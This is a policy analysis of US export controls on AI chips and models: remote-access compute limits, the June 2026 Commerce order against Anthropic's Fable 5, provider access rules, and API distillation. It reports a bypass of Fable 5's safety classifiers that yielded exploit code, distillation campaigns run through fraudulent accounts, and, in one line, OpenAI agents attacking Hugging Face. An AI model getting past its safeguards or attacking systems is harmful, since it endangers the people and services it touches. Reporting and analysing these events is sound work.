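BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments to BIS every month. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on weights.

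### A second test, based on the 2023 rule

In the preamble, BIS also now maintains that "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule has always covered chips in a data centre where a restricted-country company is the only remote user or the main one, with more than half of the total compute. BIS says companies that broke the requirement in the past should report themselves.

The older test depends on the customer's share of the data centre, while the new one depends on the amount of computing power. The results below assume that a single company from a restricted country rents H100s full time.

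| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the company | Aggregate TPP rented | Above the new limit? | More than half the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |

A Chinese company could thus rent 600 H100s from a large cloud provider but not all 600 from a small one, even though it could do the same work on them. This difference makes sense if BIS wants to stop companies from setting up small data centres abroad for a single Chinese customer, but little sense as a limit on training or serving.

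### Measuring access to shared chips

TPP measures a chip's peak performance, but access depends on how long a customer has the chip and how many others are using it. The rule's limit does not depend on how long the chips are rented. If one customer rents 700 H100s for a year and another rents 7,000 for a week, the first gets about five times as many chip-hours, but only the second exceeds the limit.

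The limit therefore slows training more than it restricts the total training compute a customer can obtain. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s could perform about 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year. By the earlier estimate, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took only slightly more, though that estimate leaves out experiments and reinforcement learning. Few frontier developers would want a training run to take a year, but one that accepted the delay could stay under the limit and still get most of the way to the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

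It is also unclear how to count one customer's share of pooled capacity. If a customer may use any of 2,000 H100s but takes only a quarter of their time, its access could count as 31.7 million TPP, based on all the chips it can use, or 7.9 million, based on average use. With a reserved block of 500 chips, both methods would give the same figure. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute for restricted-country customers from the rest, which would make the count easier. It also expects the threshold and the rules for adding up capacity to be important subjects for comments.

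Batching makes it harder to assign TPP to individual customers in serving, because hundreds of them may share the same chips at once. An operator could divide the TPP among customers by token count, but a prompt token takes much less chip time than an output token. It could instead divide the TPP by what each customer pays, but prices also include margins and discounts. BIS's definition of the limit doesn't provide for either method.

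It is unclear whether the limit applies to each restricted-country company separately or to all such companies using the same data centre. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 H100s each (7.9 million TPP per company), so that only their combined use exceeds the limit. Katten describes the limit as applying to access by one such company, whereas WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". Counting their use together fits better with BIS's aim of controlling what a data centre supplies. It would also mean that a customer could push a data centre over the limit because of other customers it knew nothing about.

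### Three cases

A Chinese developer that rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model is using 31.7 million TPP, well over the limit. A supplier who knows about the arrangement needs a licence to send the chips, and if they are already in place, the data centre needs one to continue past the 90-day period. New shipments to Malaysia also require a licence because of their destination, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. An American cloud company in Malaysia would be exempt from this second requirement but not the first. The rules are clear on this case, except that BIS's authority over chips already installed is doubtful.

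If the developer rents 700 chips instead, it stays below the new limit. Its use could still break the older rule, as BIS interprets it, if the data centre has fewer than 1,400 similar chips.

The result under the new limit would be the same if the developer rented the 2,000 chips to serve its users, because the rule depends on who receives the computing power. The users could be in China, Malaysia or France, but the customer would still be the developer, which has its headquarters in China. If an independent Malaysian company downloaded the developer's open-weight model and ran it for its own users, the compute would not normally be for a Chinese company. That might change if the developer were paying for the service or taking most of the revenue.

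Serving is easier than training to divide among data centres. The developer could rent 3,500 H100s, 700 from each of five unconnected operators, and run separate copies of its model at each. If every operator had enough other customers, none would exceed the limit in either test. Training a single model this way would be difficult, because connecting the sites closely enough would probably make them linked data centres. When serving, the developer's software might still have to direct users to whichever site had spare capacity. BIS could call that balancing workloads across linked data centres, even though the operators had no connection. It is unclear from the definition whether a link created by the customer counts.

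The third case is an American company that sells API access to a Chinese-owned firm. If the model runs in the United States, the new limit does not apply. The National Law Review explains that BIS's rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, and chips installed in an American data centre have not left the country. BIS's older view of remotely hosted software supports the same conclusion. For the same reason, the Chinese developer in the first case could train its model on chips rented in Virginia without a licence under this rule. Other laws could still prevent either arrangement. The next section covers orders on access to particular models.

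When an API runs on chips abroad, the preamble's phrase about "providing SI models" to a restricted-country company appears to cover it if the developer is a customer of the data centre, such as an American developer that rents chips from a foreign operator and sells API access to a Chinese-owned firm. If the developer owns the data centre, BIS would have to argue that API access is itself access to computing power. The Chinese-owned firm benefits from the chips but cannot choose what they run. "Providing" a model could also mean handing over the weights, but the word is used for API services often enough that a careful company would probably not rely on that reading.

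Even if API use counts, one customer's share of a provider's computing capacity would exceed the limit only with very heavy use. By the earlier calculation for a model with 200 billion active weights, chips at the limit could generate about 16 billion tokens a day, nearly a tenth of the output of DeepSeek's whole service in early 2025. If BIS instead counted every chip that might handle the customer's requests, a single request to a large data centre could exceed the limit. That would make the limit almost meaningless, so the share of capacity is the more plausible measure. A provider with many Chinese-owned customers could still reach the limit if BIS added their shares together.

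The location of the chips therefore makes a large legal difference, though an API customer would probably not notice it. One request may go to Virginia and the next to Singapore, depending on where there is spare capacity. A provider worried about the rule could send all requests from restricted-country companies to its American data centres. This would remove the risk to its chips abroad without changing those companies' access to the model.

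### The dispute over BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. BIS calls the remote access rule a logical extension of its existing controls. Its argument is strongest for new shipments, because it has long been able to refuse a licence because of how the buyer will use a product. If a chip supplier knows that a data centre will rent the chips to a Chinese developer, BIS can regulate the sale without regulating the rental itself.

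The argument is weaker when the chips are already in a data centre and only the customer changes, because they keep the same owner and stay in the same building. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user. But if each new rental is such a change, it is hard to see why providing computing capacity as a service was outside the regulations in 2009 and 2014. WilmerHale describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority to services provided by people outside the United States. It regards BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that new legislation seemed necessary. That support is suggestive but not decisive, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

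BIS's claim that the prohibition had existed all along has drawn more criticism. The National Law Review mocks it, noting that the October 2023 rule did not expressly cover renting. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the previous rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access from third countries.

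BIS could have stated its view in its guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that suppliers needed licences for companies from restricted countries, even those located elsewhere. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* dates the requirement to November 2023. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also told genuine data centre operators that the guidance did not oblige them to stop using their chips if they otherwise complied with the regulations. That condition leaves room for other violations, so the guidance does not contradict the bureau's later interpretation. Still, an operator with a Chinese customer would hardly have concluded from it that the arrangement had been illegal for two and a half years.

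The words "for an entity" can support BIS's reading, but a company accused of breaking the rule in 2024 could reasonably reply that BIS had said the opposite in its published opinions. Companies now must decide whether to report past rentals that they may have had good reason to think were legal. For rentals after 19 November 2026, they can no longer claim they had no warning, though they can still argue that BIS lacked the power to impose the requirement.

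If a court accepted that argument for installed chips but upheld the controls on new shipments, data centres could keep renting out the hardware they already had. Those chips would eventually be too slow for frontier training runs, but developers could use them to serve models for longer.

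## Government orders and company rules on access to models

The rules on chips and rented compute mostly do not cover a foreign customer who uses an American model running on chips in the United States. To limit that kind of use, a government has to regulate the model itself or the company that serves it. BIS first tried to regulate models in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the rule controlled only their weights.

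### The control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry, 4E091, to the bureau's control list for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials justified the new controls on the grounds that such models might aid weapons programmes, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They used training compute as a proxy for performance. Perkins Coie estimated at the time that the threshold was about twice the training compute of the most advanced models, so the control did not yet cover any of them.

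BIS worried that companies could evade a control on weights even more easily than one on chips, because anyone with a copy can send it across the world at once. It therefore required a licence for every destination, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners were exempt if they kept the weights in secure facilities outside the embargoed countries. BIS would presume denial for companies based anywhere else. An American developer could therefore have run its model in its own data centre in Singapore, but would probably not have got a licence to give the weights to a Singaporean company.

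The control also applied to closed models trained abroad on chips that BIS regulated. Gibson Dunn expected this to cover nearly all closed models above the threshold, but doubted that BIS could enforce it.

Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one. BIS would control a closed model built on an open one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. A developer starting from an open model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could therefore have added about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> more before the controls applied.

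The rule's controls on model weights did not restrict API access or hosted inference, because the weights stay with the provider. A company in Beijing could therefore have used a model through an API even though nobody could legally send it the weights. The rule's conditions on chips were mainly about training. Companies that bought chips under the exemption for close partners had to certify that they would not rent companies based elsewhere enough compute to train a model covered by 4E091.

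BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Many lawyers described the rule as rescinded, but a July 2026 article on Mondaq points out that its text, including the weights control, remained in the regulations. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS later repealed the Diffusion Rule in the remote access rule, noting that it "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so there is no record of how a control on weights would have worked in practice.

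### The June 2026 access order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme.

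Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon told senior officials on the evening of 11 June, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* in the newsletter keepingpacenews. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. the next day.

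Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person in any country, including its own foreign employees. Under the export regulations, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule. It had restricted Nvidia's H20 chip the same way in 2025.

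Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, though its older models stayed available. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explained that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A provider can usually estimate where a request comes from, but location does not show citizenship. For example, a French engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa was a foreign person under the order.

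The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the administration had also lost trust in the company because of its conduct (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known.

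Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, foreign users could get most of what the order denied them elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach this conclusion. It also tested only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so its tests are weak evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked. The government published no evidence that the method was dangerous.

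On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not apply to Fable 5. Four days later, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

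Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and a significant amount of compute for testing and research. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after dropping the legal requirement.

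### Treating access as an export

Commerce gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

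The bigger novelty was to treat the use of a model as an export of it. American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A company in California makes one when it shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer. But a Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the code, and under BIS's earlier opinions on remotely hosted software, such use was not an export.

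The government's best reply is that a customer can collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation, a process called distillation, so access can lead to a transfer of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, raises this possibility and compares it with existing rules on software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from compiled code, but the regulations do not treat giving compiled code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. BIS has also said that potential access to technology is not a release. Both points count against the government's theory, though large-scale distillation may transfer more than either rule was written to address.

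Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have wanted to control. Weights are the clearest case of technology, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not its customers. Particular answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That argument fits the government's concern better than a theory about all access, but it would justify blocking only dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign use would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

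The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would not have solved the problem either, because it did not apply to API use. The pending Remote Access Security Act raises the same doubt about BIS's authority here as it does for rented compute. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

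### Speed, precision and the cost to allies

The order worked faster than any control on hardware could. Amazon's warning led to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, because Anthropic held the weights and controlled every route to the models. The government also saved time by not consulting other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had no interagency review and needed none, according to S&amp;P Global (2026).

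The government's action did much worse on precision. The government wanted to keep the models from foreign nationals, but every American customer lost access too. It also acted against only one company, although Anthropic says rivals' models had the same abilities. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that a bipartisan group of House members had asked whether other companies should expect similar treatment. The letter of 26 June was more precise because it named organisations that could receive the model. A provider can manage such a list for a small programme, but not for a service that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people.

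Unlike the Diffusion Rule, which distinguished close partners from other countries, the June order treated a British hospital and a Russian intelligence service alike. It applied to Britain even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. At a G7 lunch attended by Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could turn off AI overnight, both the economies that depend on AI and the companies that sell it would suffer.

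Allies have few alternatives of their own. The July article on Mondaq cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI development. It also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first on a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights. If access to American models looks unreliable, a foreign company has a reason to choose a model like Kimi K3, even if it is somewhat worse at other tasks.

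China could also restrict foreign access to its models, and the Mondaq article warns customers that Chinese models carry their own political risks. But Chinese developers often publish the weights of their leading models, so the Chinese government has less control over existing models than the United States has over Fable 5. It could order a company to close its API to foreigners or keep the next model's weights private, but it could not shut down copies already running abroad.

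### Country lists and ownership tests

Providers had restricted access by country long before the June order. OpenAI and Google publish lists of places where customers may use their APIs, and neither list includes China. Anthropic has a similar list, and in September 2025 it also barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the customer operates. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or work with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to develop competing ones.

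A country list depends on where the customer is, so a Chinese group can satisfy it by opening an account through a foreign subsidiary. Reports published in July 2026 said OpenAI and Google were serving Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Singapore is on both companies' lists, so this would not in itself break a rule based on location. The same arrangement would break Anthropic's rule, which is based on ownership. A subsidiary can also pass answers or account access to colleagues in China, and the provider may see only requests from Singapore.

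The table compares the two kinds of company rule with the June order, assuming that each subsidiary is wholly owned by its parent and that the provider knows the relevant facts.

| Customer | June 2026 order | Country list alone | Country list with ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| French company in Paris | Licence needed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Indian citizen on a temporary visa, working for an American company in Ohio | Licence needed | Allowed | Allowed |
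| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed | Allowed | Refused |
| Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, with only American staff | Probably no licence needed | Allowed | Refused |

The last row shows an odd gap in the June order. For people in allied countries, the order was far broader than the company rules, but a Chinese group could probably have kept its access through an American subsidiary, unless the provider knew that someone abroad was using the account. An ownership test covers this case directly.

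Ownership is harder to check than location. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a customer. The Chinese company can control the customer, but multiplying the two stakes gives it only a 36% share. Anthropic's policy also refers to control from unsupported regions, so Anthropic could still refuse the customer, but it would first have to find out who owned the holding company. If the customer buys through a reseller, the check takes another step. If Anthropic refuses, the customer can try a rival with a looser rule, so one provider's policy does more to protect its own models than to limit what Chinese companies can use.

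### Staged release

Providers have also limited access to their most capable models by choosing customers individually. Anthropic offered an earlier Mythos model only to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. When it released the next generation in June, it gave Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the selected organisations. A rule based on training compute could not have separated the two, since they share an underlying model and differ in the safeguards that Anthropic runs around it.

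OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages, but at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced a release to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, calling this a short-term step towards wider access. The July Mondaq article adds that OpenAI reportedly agreed to let the government approve some customers. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation on new models, but officials made their request to OpenAI while Fable 5 was still switched off, so the company had good reason to think that refusing could have serious consequences.

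The idea of giving different users different rights predates these releases. *Policy Approaches*, from the Commerce Department's NTIA, had described a "structured access" system to determine who could run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products. Such a system is more flexible than allowing or blocking access for everyone. For example, a hospital's security team could use a model to find flaws in its own software, while someone with a new account could not.

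Staged release gives defenders time to repair systems before attackers have a similar tool, but it may not give them long. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, was comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. These are general comparisons, so the delay for a particular cyber skill could be longer or shorter.

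### Provider discretion and law

A provider can control individual requests better than a government can, and it can change a classifier within days. Most of Anthropic's response to the June dispute consisted of request-level controls like these. A useful statute at that level of detail would be hard to write and would soon be out of date.

A provider earns money from the customers it is supposed to refuse, and others bear most of the harm if it makes a mistake. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that control of use makes companies gatekeepers for public policy while their commercial incentives remain. Only a law can set one rule for all providers, which currently differ in how they treat Chinese-owned subsidiaries. If giving these subsidiaries access is a security risk, it makes little sense for the answer to depend on which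 American company they ask. If it is not, Anthropic's rule turns away lawful business for a reason that its rivals do not share.

In the June order, which is sometimes treated as evidence against giving governments this power, Commerce acted on disputed facts through an unpublished letter. It never explained why one company's model needed a licence when others did not. Anthropic warned that if a single narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model, since none can prevent every bypass. That is a strong objection to the standard Commerce appeared to use, but a weaker objection to legislation, because the lack of a standard was much of the problem.

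Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set the standards and procedure. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step, having BIS publish a temporary entry on its control list that describes the technical features of the models it is concerned about. The entry would at least apply to every developer with a similar model, though BIS would still have to show that access to such a model is an export. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

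Government orders and company rules can work together. A law could decide which groups may not use a class of model, set out the evidence needed for an emergency order and provide for a quick appeal, while providers continued to filter requests. The law would also have to settle how much providers must know about their users. Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in June if it had already known every user's nationality, but it would have had to check the identity documents of everyone who used the model, including people with no connection to any security risk.

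## Records of what users and rival developers obtain through APIs

Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in June 2026, but it does estimate which country each conversation comes from. It publishes the results in its Economic Index, a series of reports on samples of about a million conversations. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic estimated that the United States accounted for 21.6% of the use of its chatbot, Claude.ai, so more than three-quarters of the use was abroad. Control of chips is much more concentrated. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%.

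### Use by country, income and price

India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea came next in 2025. In a later edition, Anthropic (2026) named the United States, India, Japan, the UK and South Korea as the leading users. Because these totals partly reflect population, Anthropic also divides each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age people. On this measure, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9 in 2025, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India had 5.8% of all use that November, second to the United States, but Anthropic ranked it 101st of 116 countries per head. Tarre (2026) reports in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that Australia ranked first per head by July 2026, with more than six times the use its population would predict.

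Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimates the share of working-age people who use any generative AI product. In the second half of 2025, the United Arab Emirates led with 64%, followed by Singapore with 61%. The United States ranked 24th, with 28%, despite its lead in chips and models.

Income explains much of the pattern. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head scored about 0.7% higher on its index. If that held at all income levels, a country with ten times the income would use Claude about five times as much. Richer countries also have better internet connections and more office work, so the figure does not isolate the effect of price. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's data, found that ChatGPT use grew especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, most of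 whom paid nothing.

Price matters more to someone who wants a model to work all day. A million output tokens from Anthropic's Fable cost $50, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). A research agent writing 50 tokens a second nonstop would therefore cost $216 a day, before any charge for input. A company could afford this much more easily than a student could, but a server that could run such a model would cost either of them far more.

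Access also depends on where users live, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Microsoft found that DeepSeek's service was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services are restricted or absent. People there still use AI, but mostly from a different supplier.

Anthropic's index shows that business use differs from private use, though it does not name companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic in February 2026, compared with 19% on Claude.ai, and that coding was moving to the API. Through the API, software teams can build a model into a product without running any chips. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on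 Claude. The profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio was in a country that Anthropic does not serve, so it bought access from resellers.

Companies that own chips can also use an API to add engineering labour. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and to research model architecture, and the Chinese company SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. In such cases the model does the customer's research work, rather than just supplying answers to copy, and it runs on chips belonging to Anthropic or its cloud suppliers.

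### What the usage records miss

A country's share of conversations can differ greatly from its share of compute. Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. If two countries had the same number of conversations, one whose users mostly built apps could use fifteen times as many tokens as one whose users mostly asked for explanations.

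The index's API figures also cover only traffic that goes directly to Anthropic and leave out customers who reach Claude through a cloud company. OpenAI's study covers consumer accounts but not the company's API or business plans. Neither company can count people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a growing number of American start-ups using Chinese models, and neither company can count those start-ups either.

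Location records are unreliable where they matter most for export policy. Anthropic found 5,380 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, and most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. These accounts may not affect the index's country figures, which cover Claude.ai, but private users in China also hide their location. Singapore has less than a thousandth of the world's working-age people, so disguised users amounting to 0.1% of global use would raise its score by more than one point if they appeared to be there. Singapore's high score is probably mostly real, given its wealth, but the published figures don't show how much of it comes from users in China.

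Some people also use a model without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same. Forwarding so few requests would have done little to ease a chip shortage at Moonshot. At 5,000 tokens a request, generating the answers would have taken about seven H100s, by the earlier estimate of 247 tokens per chip per second. The answers were more valuable to Moonshot as training data, and Anthropic says Moonshot kept them.

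### How distillation works

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a developer first collects prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher, often several times each, and stores the answers. It then filters out bad answers by running tests on code, comparing final answers with known solutions or having another model grade them.

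The remaining pairs of prompts and answers become training examples. For each one, the student reads the prompt x and estimates the probability of every token y in the teacher's answer, given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

loss = − log P(y<sub>1</sub> | x) − log P(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) − log P(y<sub>3</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>) − …

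If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 50%, that word adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at 90%. Over many examples, the student learns to write what the teacher would have written, including its reasoning steps if the teacher's output includes them.

A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student then learns from its own text and may eventually do better than the teacher, because judging an answer is often easier than producing it.

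Distillation easily transfers a model's style but transfers general knowledge badly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the copies competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of abilities the training data covered poorly, the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Starting with a better model helped more than adding answers. This makes sense, because an answer about one drug or court case teaches a model little about any other.

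Safeguards also transfer poorly. A refusal appears in the data only if someone asks for something the teacher model will refuse, and a developer collecting answers to coding problems rarely does. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the examples contained little about them, but it has published no figures. The result is plausible if the student model learned how to reason through long problems and could apply that skill to knowledge it already had.

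### Controlled results from 2025

Researchers have transferred reasoning more successfully than any other skill. Two experiments from early 2025 used student models of the same size and the same test, AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples made largely with R1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 examples, with reasoning they obtained from a Google model through its API.

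| Model | Examples from a teacher | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, unchanged | None | 26.7% |
| The same model after s1's training | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B base model after its own reinforcement learning | None | 47.0% |
| The same base model after distillation from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| R1, the teacher | None | 79.8% |

Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU hours. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples chosen at random, it scored only 36.7%. Training on their whole collection of 59,000 took 394 GPU hours and produced a score of 53.3%, which differs from s1's by 3.3 points, or one problem on the 30-problem test.

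DeepSeek's comparison is more informative because both models started from the same base model. The one trained on R1's outputs did far better than the one trained with reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to improve a small model, but that surpassing the teacher may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

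Training a good model from scratch still takes a great deal of compute. The s1 training took seven H100 hours, or about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND formula comes to about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the 32-billion-weight version that s1 used as its student. The s1 training used about a 350,000th of that compute. It drew out and organised abilities that the student already had from Alibaba's training.

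A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. *OpenThoughts* (Guha and colleagues, 2025) ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on training data and then trained a 7-billion-weight model on 1.2 million examples. That model scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15.3 points above DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size. Its teacher was QwQ-32B, which taught better than R1 even though R1 scored higher on several of the same kinds of test. A rival cut off from the best American model could therefore still learn a good deal from a weaker one.

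These tests are narrow, and software can check the answers. They show that a model can learn a particular skill from few examples, but a developer that wants a model to handle thousands of kinds of work has to collect examples of each. What Anthropic describes in its records is closer to this broader kind of collection.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic published counts for five developers that add up to about 190 million exchanges.

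| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

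The September total combines periods of very different length, so it is not a rate. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over a fortnight, about half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. The total also combines different activities. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer its own customers. The rise from 16 to 190 million may partly reflect better detection. But the counts leave out transcripts that developers bought from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

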